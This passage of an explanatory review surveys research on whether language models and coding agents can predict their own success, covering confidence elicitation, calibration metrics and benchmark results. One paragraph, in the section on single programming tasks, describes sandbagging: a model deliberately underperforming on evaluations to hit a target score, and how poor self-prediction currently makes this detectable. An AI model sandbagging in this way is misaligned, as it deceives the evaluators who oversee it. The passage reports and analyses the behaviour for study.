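# Can language models predict which tasks they will fail at?

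## How a forecast of one's own failure is obtained and scored

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser. Both fail at some of the tasks people give them, and since about 2022 a growing number of researchers have tested whether the models can tell which ones. The answer matters to anyone deciding which tasks to give them. It also matters for AI systems that modify themselves, which need some idea of what they do badly before they can work on it.

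*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a software engineer who has to fix an error in an authentication service. Before delegating the job, she asks for the chance that a coding agent will succeed and gets an estimate of 72%, because the error message points directly to the problem. While the agent works, another agent built on the same model checks its progress and estimates 78%. A reviewing agent then reads the finished patch and estimates 92%. A final reviewer, told to look for bugs, still estimates 85%, but the patch fails.

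### Before, during and after

The engineer asked three questions: will this succeed, is it succeeding, and did it succeed? The 72% is in-advance confidence, the probability of success a model states before it attempts a task. The 78% is the probability it states during the attempt. The 92% is after-the-fact confidence, the probability it gives that finished work is correct.

Forecasts made before, during and after a task serve different decisions. A good forecast made beforehand can avoid an attempt that would fail. It can also be used to set how many turns and how much thinking an agent gets, or to send the task to a stronger model, which is the intended use in *Blind Spots* (2026). A forecast made during the work can be used to stop the run or bring in a person. One made afterwards can help decide which patches a person reviews and which are accepted without review.

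In-advance forecasts also rest on different evidence from later ones, so experimenters have to stop the model from starting the task before it makes its forecast. The in-advance agent in the study by Kaddour and colleagues could read the code and its history but could not change or run anything, because otherwise it might have started solving the problem and judged its own partial solution. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, faced the same problem with reasoning models, which can completely solve a short programming task in the hidden working they write before replying. A forecast made after that working would not be a real in-advance forecast, so for short tasks they set the budget for hidden reasoning to zero.

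When an agent is questioned during a task, its confidence in the current step is weak evidence about whether the whole task will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step task that depends on a single coin toss. If both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, an agent that gives each step a 50% chance is right about each step. Multiplying the two figures gives 25% for the task, but the true chance is 50%. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the same estimates are still right and their product is still 25%, but the task can never succeed. The experimenter therefore has to ask about the final outcome.

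### Four ways to get a number

The simplest way to obtain a forecast is to ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. This verbalized confidence adds only a few words of output and works even when a company lets outsiders see only the model's text. However, the stated confidence changes with the wording of the request. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most benchmarks use one fixed wording and so assume that phrasing makes no difference. Models also favour high, round figures. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Researchers are still studying how models produce the stated number. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026)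 contrasts two accounts. The number may directly reflect how probable the answer's words were, or it may rest on a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

Another method uses the model's token probabilities instead of its written reply. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, showed a model a question and a response, asked for a "yes" or "no" on whether the response was correct, and took the probability of "yes" as the confidence. The same procedure without the response gives a forecast before the model attempts the question. This method requires access to the token probabilities. Using the probability of the answer itself can understate confidence, because answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris"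 and "It's Paris", split the probability between them.

Measuring output consistency also requires only the model's text. The experimenter asks the same question repeatedly and measures how concentrated the answers are on one option, so eight matching answers out of ten give 0.8. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) puts the computation at roughly ten times that of a single answer. Lin and colleagues explain that the method is harder to apply to agents, because two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls to an outside service may return different ones. Each sample is also an attempt at the task, so the forecast comes too late to save the work of attempting it. The method also assigns full confidence to a model that makes the same mistake every time.

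The last method uses a probe, a small classifier trained here to predict success from a model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text). Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, recorded the activations at the final token of each question, before the model had written anything, and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the answer would be right. Running a probe takes very little compute, but fitting one requires access to the model's internals and a set of questions with known results. Probing also changes what "the model knows" means, because a probe may find a usable signal in a model that states 100% confidence for everything, and then the experimenter has the forecast rather than the model.

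### Scoring a set of forecasts

A single forecast is nearly impossible to judge by its result. The reviewing agent gave 92% to a patch that failed, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also see about eight failures in every hundred forecasts of 92%. Researchers therefore score forecasts over sets of tasks. For each task, *p* is the forecast probability of success, from 0 to 1, and *y* is the result, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

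Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and success rates: a calibrated model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. Overconfidence is the mean of *p* minus the mean of *y*, when the difference is positive. Errors in opposite directions cancel because this compares two averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents them from cancelling across different levels of confidence. It groups forecasts into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between mean *p* and mean *y* in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that agents halfway through long tasks gave themselves a 77% chance of success on average but succeeded on 31%. Their overconfidence was 46 points, and their ECE was also 0.46. The two match only when practically every bin errs in the same direction,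 so these agents were overconfident at practically every level of confidence they stated.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks the model succeeds at than to tasks it fails. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so dividing all of them by ten would leave it unchanged.

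The Brier score is the mean of (*p* − *y*)². Lower is better, and it responds to calibration and discrimination together.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating between successes and failures, and can discriminate perfectly while being poorly calibrated. Suppose an agent solves five of ten tasks. Forecaster A assigns every task a 50% chance of success, so it is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. Forecaster B assigns 95% to each task the agent goes on to solve and 80% to each task it goes on to fail, so it discriminates perfectly but is poorly calibrated.

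| | A | B | B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast on the five solved tasks | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Forecast on the five failed tasks | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 37.5 points | 0 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.425 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0 |

There are 25 ways to pair a solved task with a failed one. B puts the solved task higher in all 25, and A ties in all 25. B's Brier score is (5 × 0.05² + 5 × 0.80²) / 10, or about 0.32, which is worse than A's. Yet A's forecasts are no use for choosing among the tasks, because they are all the same. B's forecasts don't help someone who takes them literally and attempts every task above 50%, since that means all ten. But a record of B's forecasts would show that every task rated 80% ended in failure. Replacing 95% with 100% and 80% with 0% then makes B's forecasts perfect, as long as new tasks resemble the old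 ones. No such rule can improve A's ability to distinguish the tasks, because it would give all ten the same new number.

A standard decomposition of the Brier score, which Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy (1973), shows why. The score equals a calibration penalty, minus a reward for separating successes from failures, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. The score for A is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and the score for B is 0.32 − 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.32. Rescaling the forecasts removes the calibration penalty, but it cannot separate successes from failures if the original forecasts did not.

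Some real forecasters resemble A. In one test in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter model, without special training, stated exactly 0.50 at the start of every task. Unlike A, it was poorly calibrated, since it succeeded on only about 20% of the tasks. Kaddour and colleagues come close to producing an A by recalibrating a model's forecasts. When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches, its forecasts had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated numbers to past results, reduced the ECE to 0.01. The adjusted forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated but still barely distinguish good patches from bad ones, because a rising curve doesn't change their order.

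Each of these scores can be misleading. ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. Putting B's 80% and 95% forecasts into one wide bin lowers it from 0.425 to 0.375. The Brier score depends on how hard the tasks are. A forecaster who always states the overall success rate *s* scores *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when half the tasks succeed and 0.16 when a fifth do, so a score of 0.20 is better than this baseline in the first case but worse in the second. AUROC can reward a signal that has nothing to do with confidence. If an experimenter pools forecasts from every step of many runs, counting the steps may do as well as the agent's stated confidence, because failed and successful runs differ in length. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* avoids this problem by comparing forecasts made at the start of each run, where a step counter scores exactly 0.5.

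### Where the question came from

Much of this vocabulary comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. It tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. The larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made their calibration worse.

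The researchers then had models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, they pasted the answer into a new prompt, asked the model whether it was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability it assigned to (A). This probability, which they called P(True), measures the model's confidence after it has answered. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50%. Including twenty examples improved calibration. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question helped it identify correct answers, mostly when answers were short.

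P(IK), for "I know", is the counterpart estimated before the model answers. The team sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and measured the share that were right. They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict that share from the question alone. Later work calls the measured share of a model's attempts at one task that succeed a solve rate. It is an imperfect measure of knowledge because a model can be right by chance. For example, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random.

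On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) reached an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, the same predictor scored 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on writing Python functions and 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. Its calibration on these unfamiliar tasks was often poor, which limits what rescaling can fix in practice. P(IK) did respond sensibly to context, rising from 18% to 78% on an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

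Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on human ratings that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models looked badly calibrated, but dividing the raw scores behind their probabilities by 2.5, which flattens the distribution, largely fixed the problem on three tests. Kaddour and colleagues later extended P(IK) to agents as P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", where success means completing a whole sequence of edits, commands and tests.

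### Knowing oneself, or knowing what is hard

A model can forecast its failures well without any self-knowledge. A student who predicts failure on the last question of an exam may only have noticed that last questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues raised this objection to their own results in a footnote, saying the model could be learning "how hard is this question in general?"

Other early work conflated questions that nobody can answer with questions that the model can't answer. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, measured what they called self-knowledge with 1,032 questions that have no definite answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe, and 2,337 that do. A model scored well by expressing doubt only about the first group. GPT-4 scored 75% and human volunteers 85%. But the questions in the first group are unanswerable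 for everyone, so a model can recognize them without knowing anything about its own abilities. The scoring also penalized self-knowledge in the ordinary sense, because GPT-4 answered only 43% of the answerable questions correctly, and expressing doubt about the rest would have lowered its score.

A fairer test compares a model's forecasts about itself with forecasts from another source. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would correctly answer items from a broad multiple-choice exam. Its predictions were right 77.6% of the time, while those of Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model, were right 78.2% of the time on the same task. This similarity is weak evidence because Llama3-70B answers about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would have scored about as well. When the models were given the finished answers, Qwen judged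 both its own answers and Llama's more accurately than Llama did. The researchers attributed this to Qwen's greater factual knowledge.

AUROC does not reward a forecaster for always saying "correct", and Ashuach and colleagues used it to compare probes. A probe reading one model's activations predicted another model's successes about as well as a probe on that model itself. This seems to be because models mostly fail on the same questions. The study used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and pairs of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the questions where they differed, probes on a model's own activations had a small advantage of around 5% for facts and none for mathematics.

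Kadavath and colleagues had found something similar with two models of equal size trained on different text. On trivia questions that only one of the two could answer, each model's P(IK) averaged about six points higher for the questions it got right than for those the other got right. So the models have some self-knowledge, at least about facts, but most of the accuracy of these forecasts comes from judging how hard a question is, which another model could also do.

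A general sense of how difficult tasks are may be enough for deciding whether to attempt one, but an improvement loop needs more. In an improvement loop, an AI system repeatedly finds weaknesses, changes itself or its successor, and keeps the changes it judges better. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that notices it submits patches untested, drafts an instruction to run tests first, tries the instruction on other tasks and then adopts it. Forecasts made before an attempt could guide the search for weaknesses, and those made afterwards could help decide which changes to keep. A forecaster with only a general sense of difficulty would direct the search towards tasks that are hard for every model and miss the easy ones that this particular system gets wrong.

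## Experiments that ask before the attempt

The simplest way to test whether a model can predict its own success is to show it a task, ask how likely it is to succeed, and then have it do the task in a separate conversation. In experiments with programming and command-line tasks, every model's predicted success rate was higher than its actual one. But Variengien (2026) found in *LLMs don't know who they are* that the newest models underestimated themselves when asked how capable they are in general.

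### Single programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues ran a basic version of the test in December 2025, using the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each task describes what a function should do, what it takes in and returns, and which libraries it should use, and gives an example of its use. The researchers first showed each model the task and told it not to solve it. They warned that it might have to solve the problem later, and that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake". They asked only for its chance of success as a percentage. They wanted the models to consider the question carefully, but did not explicitly tell them to avoid overconfidence. Each model then wrote the function in response to a separate prompt.

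The models came from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning models ran with their hidden reasoning switched off, so that they could not work on a task before forecasting whether they would succeed.

All the models overestimated their success rates, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. In the Llama and GPT families, models with greater general ability did not make better forecasts. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell with every step up in ability and AUROC tended to rise, although most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

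The fall in overconfidence is weaker evidence of growing self-knowledge than the rise in AUROC. If every model in a family gave an average forecast of 80%, a model that solved 40% of the tasks would be overconfident by 40 points and one that solved 60% by only 20, even though neither had more self-knowledge. Barkan and colleagues also ordered the models by their average score on four benchmarks, including BigCodeBench itself, so a model's place in the order depended partly on the same success rate used to calculate its overconfidence. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on how the model ranks the tasks.

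The models had to write both their forecasts and their solutions without hidden reasoning, but the request for a forecast did not mention that the solutions would be written this way. A model that normally reasons before it answers may have forecast how well it does with reasoning, which would make it look more overconfident than it is. Barkan and colleagues call the exclusion of reasoning a significant limitation. They allowed it in another experiment, on tasks too long to solve in hidden reasoning.

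Overconfidence could help overseers detect sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's ability on an evaluation. To hit a particular low score, a model has to predict which questions it would get right. Suppose a model predicts that it will solve 80 of 100 questions but can solve only 50, and it aims to score 40. It tries half of the questions and deliberately fails the rest, but gets only about 25 right. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models they tested would miss their targets by a large and probably detectable margin. This protection would disappear if models became better at predicting which questions they can solve.

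### Command-line tasks

In *Blind Spots* (October 2026), researchers from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles asked newer models the same question about longer tasks. The tasks were for terminal agents, which configure systems, repair code and process data by typing commands and reading the results. The study used 100 tasks from the OpenThoughts-TBLite benchmark and 89 generally harder ones from Terminal-Bench 2.1. It compared GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, with Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which are both small enough to run on a consumer device. A different team had made Tmax-9B by training Qwen3.5-9B further for terminal work.

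Each model read only the task description, with no access to the computer it would work on, and gave a forecast between 0 and 1. The researchers asked five times and took the mean. They also had each model make up to 32 attempts at every task, so they could compare the forecast with a solve rate rather than the result of a single run. In the table, the mean forecast equals the success rate plus the overconfidence.

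| | GLM-5.2 | Tmax-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TBLite:** success rate | 73% | 55% | 42% |
| Mean forecast | 86% | 77% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 13 points | 22 points | 38 points |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| **Terminal-Bench 2.1:** success rate | 62% | 32% | 22% |
| Mean forecast | 77% | 56% | 63% |
| Overconfidence | 15 points | 24 points | 41 points |

The three models differ in overconfidence mainly because some solve more tasks than others. On TBLite, their success rates span 31 points, but their mean forecasts span only 9. Qwen3.5-9B was the weakest of the three. The extra training that turned it into Tmax-9B raised its success rate by 13 points, while its mean forecast fell slightly.

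The three models gave lower forecasts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was harder for them than TBLite. Their success rates were 11, 23 and 20 points lower than on TBLite, and their mean forecasts were 9, 21 and 17 points lower, so their overconfidence grew by only 2 or 3 points. With about a hundred tasks in each benchmark, chance could explain a change that small, although it was in the same direction for all three models. Subtracting a model's overconfidence on TBLite from its mean forecast on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would have predicted its success rate there to within about 3 points.

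Predicting which tasks a model will fail within one benchmark is harder. On TBLite, a forecaster who always gave the model's overall success rate would have a Brier score of 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B, and all three models did worse than that. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model can't know its success rate before it has tried anything. But if each model had given its own mean forecast (86%, 77% and 80%, respectively) for every task, its Brier score would have been the baseline plus the square of its overconfidence, or about 0.22, 0.30 and 0.39. The models got almost exactly these scores by forecasting each task separately. Their forecasts may still have ranked the tasks better than chance, because the Brier score also penalizes forecasts that are spread too widely. The study does not report AUROC, which would show whether they did.

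The forecasts were uneven, as two tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 show. On mlflow-register, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. On token-auth-websocket, both models predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did. An improvement loop that used Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts to search for weaknesses would find mlflow-register but miss token-auth-websocket.

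### Ranking questions, predicting refusals and comparing models with people

A model might be bad at stating probabilities but still able to rank questions by how hard they will be for it. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) includes a test of this. Its premise is that a language model cannot run itself to see what it would answer, so it has to estimate. The researchers gave each model 250 groups of four questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and asked it to sort each group from easiest to hardest for itself. The model then answered each question separately. A question it got wrong counted as harder than one it got right, and between two questions with the same result, the one that took more tokens counted as harder.

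Larger models put about 70% of the pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the models whose scores the researchers single out, GPT-4.1 did best, with 73%. Reasoning did not help. Four reasoning models averaged 68.3% and four comparable models without reasoning averaged 68.7%, even though the reasoning models answered more of the questions correctly (88.2% versus 80.1%).

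These results are weaker evidence about whether models can predict failure than they seem, because the test mostly measured whether models can predict the length of their own answers. When a model gets two questions both right or both wrong, the test uses the number of tokens to decide which is harder. If a model answers 88% of questions correctly, this happens for about 79% of randomly picked pairs. At 80% correct, the figure is still 68%. A model could predict length badly and still know which questions it will get wrong.

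Ezra and colleagues also asked models to predict other aspects of their behaviour. In one test, a model had to say which words it would list if asked for five associations with a target word. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 63% of the time. In another, models predicted whether they would answer or refuse each of about 1,000 questions, some of them on crime and other dangerous subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time. Some of its errors could have been replies in the wrong format, which the researchers counted as wrong. Otherwise, a score so far below the 50% expected from guessing means that the model had a consistent but mistaken idea of its own behaviour. Nearly all the models erred mostly by predicting a refusal and then answering.

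In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) similarly found that models had some skill at answering questions such as whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their final answer, but made systematic errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also among the strongest models on ordinary benchmarks, so general ability evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can predict what it will do.

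None of this shows that people would do better. Barkan and colleagues did not test people because paying them to attempt long coding tasks would have been too expensive. For a human comparison, they rely on Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), who asked both people and models for their confidence before and after trivia questions and questions about hand-drawn pictures. The models' forecasts were usually about as accurate as people's, or better, and their AUROC was similar to what Barkan and colleagues measured on programming tasks. Barkan and colleagues also cite Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), who compared models with findings from psychology and concluded that models' calibration depends less on a task's difficulty than people's does.

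But the average person is a low standard. Barkan and colleagues cite evidence that most people are poorly calibrated and a small fraction are very well calibrated, and they suggest comparing models with that fraction. Answering trivia questions is also quite unlike planning several hours of work on a computer, where an experienced engineer may know from past projects which jobs tend to go wrong. We can't tell from Cash and colleagues' results how a model's forecasts would compare with that engineer's.

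### How capable the newest models think they are

The experiments described so far concerned particular tasks or answers. On December 5, 2026, Variengien published some quick experiments on the latest Claude and OpenAI models' general beliefs about themselves. The models ran without a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and, in a chat product, usually the model's name. They could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their tier within the family, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus.

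Variengien also asked the models to estimate their own scores on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores, although Haiku is Anthropic's smallest tier. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places Fable 5.2 among the top two models on the index. For scale, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) lists two slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164.

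Variengien's explanation is that a model's idea of itself may come more from text about earlier models than from its own behaviour. The training text contains a great deal about the AI systems that existed when it was written, and nothing about how the model itself will perform once it is finished. The model is then trained on a huge number of hard tasks, but this seems to leave it with no memory of having solved them.

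A model that relies on outdated information about its own ability could make a large error. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. A leading model that estimated its own ability from the best models of a year earlier would therefore place itself about 14 points too low. For comparison, o1-mini, from September 2024, and o3, from April 2025, are only 10 points apart.

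The explanation fits two of Variengien's other observations. First, Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 made similar estimates, as expected if both drew on similar text about the same older models. Second, models barely changed their estimates when Variengien gave them web access and let them write code to test their own abilities. Most of the change came after the models worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must have been released after that date. They were therefore adjusting their estimates based on information about other models, and their own test results had hardly any effect.

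Learned modesty could also produce low estimates. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, studied eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that they write disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" more often when the prompt includes the chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation with an assistant. Without it, they write more phrases such as "I feel". In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the internal activations that controls the disclaimers. Adding it made a model disclaim as though the template were there. The study did not test estimates of ability, but it shows that a model's description of itself depends partly on the prompt's formatting. To separate modesty from outdated knowledge, researchers could ask a model to estimate the best current model's score as well as its own, because outdated knowledge would lower both estimates, while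 modesty would lower only its estimate of its own score.

For an improvement loop, the failure to learn from self-testing is more worrying than the low estimates. An outsider can correct a low estimate by giving the model its score on an index. But a loop has to find weaknesses that nobody has told it about, which it can only do if the model tries tasks and revises its estimates of its own ability based on the results.

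### How a model could make both errors

Perhaps no single model makes both errors. The models that overestimated their success on particular tasks were mostly from 2024 and 2025, plus three open models from 2026. Those that underestimated their general level were the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the trend that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Claude family has continued, Claude Fable 5.2 may be only slightly overconfident on single tasks, or even underconfident.

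None of the experiments above collected task-by-task forecasts from Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, Anthropic's technical report on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The review has headings on impossible tasks, self-serving bias and honesty, but none on forecasts of success. The closest finding it quotes comes from an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on research problems. The model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. So the newest Claude model overrates some of its work, but this finding is about how it judges ideas, not whether it can predict success on a particular task.

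One model can also make both errors, because they concern different quantities. A model's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on how it compares with other models, while its chance of solving a task depends on how its ability compares with the task's difficulty. Similarly, a student may expect to score 80% on an exam because it looks easy, but also expect to rank near the bottom of the class because everyone else will find it easy too. If the exam turns out to be hard, the student may score 60% and rank first.

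The Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that Ezra and colleagues used to compare language models across benchmarks, makes this precise. It gives the probability of success as

e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ)),

where θ is the ability of whoever takes the test and δ is the difficulty of the item. Suppose a model's ability is 2 and a task's difficulty is also 2, so its true chance is 50%. The model thinks its ability is only 1, but it also thinks the difficulty is −0.4. The difference is then 1.4, and the model forecasts 80%. It has underrated itself and is overconfident by 30 points, because it has underrated the task even more.

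If this account is right, telling the model how capable it is would make its forecasts worse. If its estimate of its own ability were corrected to 2 and its view of the task stayed the same, it would forecast 92%. To improve, it would have to get better at predicting how tasks go wrong, such as which hidden tests a plausible-looking function will fail. The account also implies that a model will overestimate the success of other models on the same tasks. Variengien's explanation covers only the low general estimates. If text about older and weaker models also shaped forecasts on single tasks, those forecasts should be too low, but in the experiments they were too high.

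Both errors would distort an improvement loop. A system that underrated its general ability might set itself goals that are too easy, while one that underrated the difficulty of particular tasks would leave out many of its failures when choosing what to work on.

### What the results depend on

Neither Barkan and colleagues nor *Blind Spots* compared different wordings of the request for a forecast. One study's prompt warned of a costly mistake, while the other's only asked for a probability. The studies also used different models and tasks, so their results don't show how much the warning mattered. The information a model receives may also matter, since an agent that can read the code before it forecasts, as in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, knows more about the task than one that sees only a description.

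Overconfidence also depends on the harness, the program that passes an agent's commands to the computer and returns the results. *Blind Spots* tested four harnesses on TBLite, with three runs each. Qwen3.5-9B solved 43% of the tasks with its best harness and 25% with its worst, while GLM-5.2 ranged from 73% to 84%. But the request for a forecast included only the task description, not which harness the model would use. If we keep each model's mean forecast from the table, Qwen3.5-9B would be overconfident by 37 points with its best harness and 55 with its worst, and GLM-5.2 by 2 points with its best and 13 with its worst.

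A benchmark's mix of tasks affects AUROC in a similar way. TBLite includes 40 easy tasks and 8 extremely hard ones, while 55 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 are of medium difficulty. A model can more easily tell which tasks it will fail when they range from trivial to nearly impossible, so the same model could get a higher AUROC on TBLite without knowing its own abilities any better.

Chance also limits AUROC when each task has only one scored attempt. Suppose a model solves half of its tasks 70% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and forecasts exactly those probabilities. Its AUROC will be only 0.70, because it will fail some of the 70% tasks and solve some of the 30% tasks. An AUROC of 0.65 would therefore be close to the best possible on these tasks, but poor on tasks that the model either always or never solves, where perfect forecasts would score 1.0.

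## Experiments that ask during and after the attempt

Two studies followed agents through software repairs to check whether their forecasts improved as they worked. For most models, the forecasts improved little or got worse, even though working on a task gives an agent new evidence, such as which files matter, which commands failed and what the finished work looks like.

### Reviewing a finished patch

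In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. On average, the tasks require changes to 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35 of the 100, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22.

For each model, the researchers ran other agents built on the same model and asked them to estimate the chance of success. One agent saw only the task and the original code. Another read the record of the work after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. A third reviewed the finished patch, and a fourth reviewed it with instructions to look for bugs. All had read-only access, so they could not run the tests. The table gives each mean forecast, followed by its AUROC.

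| Forecast made | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attempt | 70%, 0.62 | 99%, 0.53 | 64%, 0.64 |
| After 25% of the steps | 67%, 0.53 | 87%, 0.49 | 58%, 0.62 |
| After 50% | 63%, 0.51 | 80%, 0.64 | 37%, 0.52 |
| After 75% | 47%, 0.53 | 67%, 0.64 | 17%, 0.52 |
| On the finished patch | 73%, 0.58 | 77%, 0.51 | 61%, 0.55 |
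| On the finished patch, looking for bugs | 61%, 0.55 | 62%, 0.57 | 47%, 0.64 |

The agents that reviewed finished patches predicted two to three and a half times as many successes as there were. Most of the errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while 11% of the forecasts for successful attempts gave a chance below 30%.

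Seeing the patch did not help the reviewers rank the tasks either. All three models had a slightly lower AUROC after the attempt than before it, but the sample is too small to show that the patch made their judgement worse. GPT's 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, while Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. All four intervals include 0.5, so the results are also consistent with the models being unable to tell successes from failures. The overconfidence, however, is far too large to be explained by chance.

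Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws a reviewer's attention to how the code looks and away from how hard the task is. In one of their examples, the task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The agent that forecast beforehand gave a 45% chance of success. It identified the main risk, which was that the solver would need to know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser engine, without being able to look it up. The reviewer saw code that added the option and handled different software versions, thought the logic seemed sound, and gave 82%, but the patch failed. This example alone can't support the explanation, because the less confident forecaster looks more accurate whenever a patch fails, and most of the patches failed.

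### Doubt during the work

The agents that read the record of unfinished work grew less confident as the work went on. Between the first and last checkpoints, GPT's mean forecast fell by 20 points and Claude's by 41. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Stopping runs early when confidence drops would work only if it dropped mainly on attempts that were going wrong, but the average forecasts for successes and failures stayed within about 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), so a rule that stopped its runs after a sharp fall would have stopped a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

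GPT's growing doubt improved its calibration but not its discrimination. After 75% of the steps, its ECE was 0.19, the lowest at any stage, but its AUROC was still 0.53.

Claude's mean forecast of success was 17% three-quarters of the way through an attempt, but 61% when a new agent reviewed the finished patch, possibly because a reviewer who sees only the patch misses the failed commands and abandoned ideas in the record of the run. In this experiment, however, those signs of trouble did little to predict which attempts would fail.

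Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in several Claude models. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark of software repairs, allowing up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent doing the task estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its solution. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that they were evaluating the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the task.

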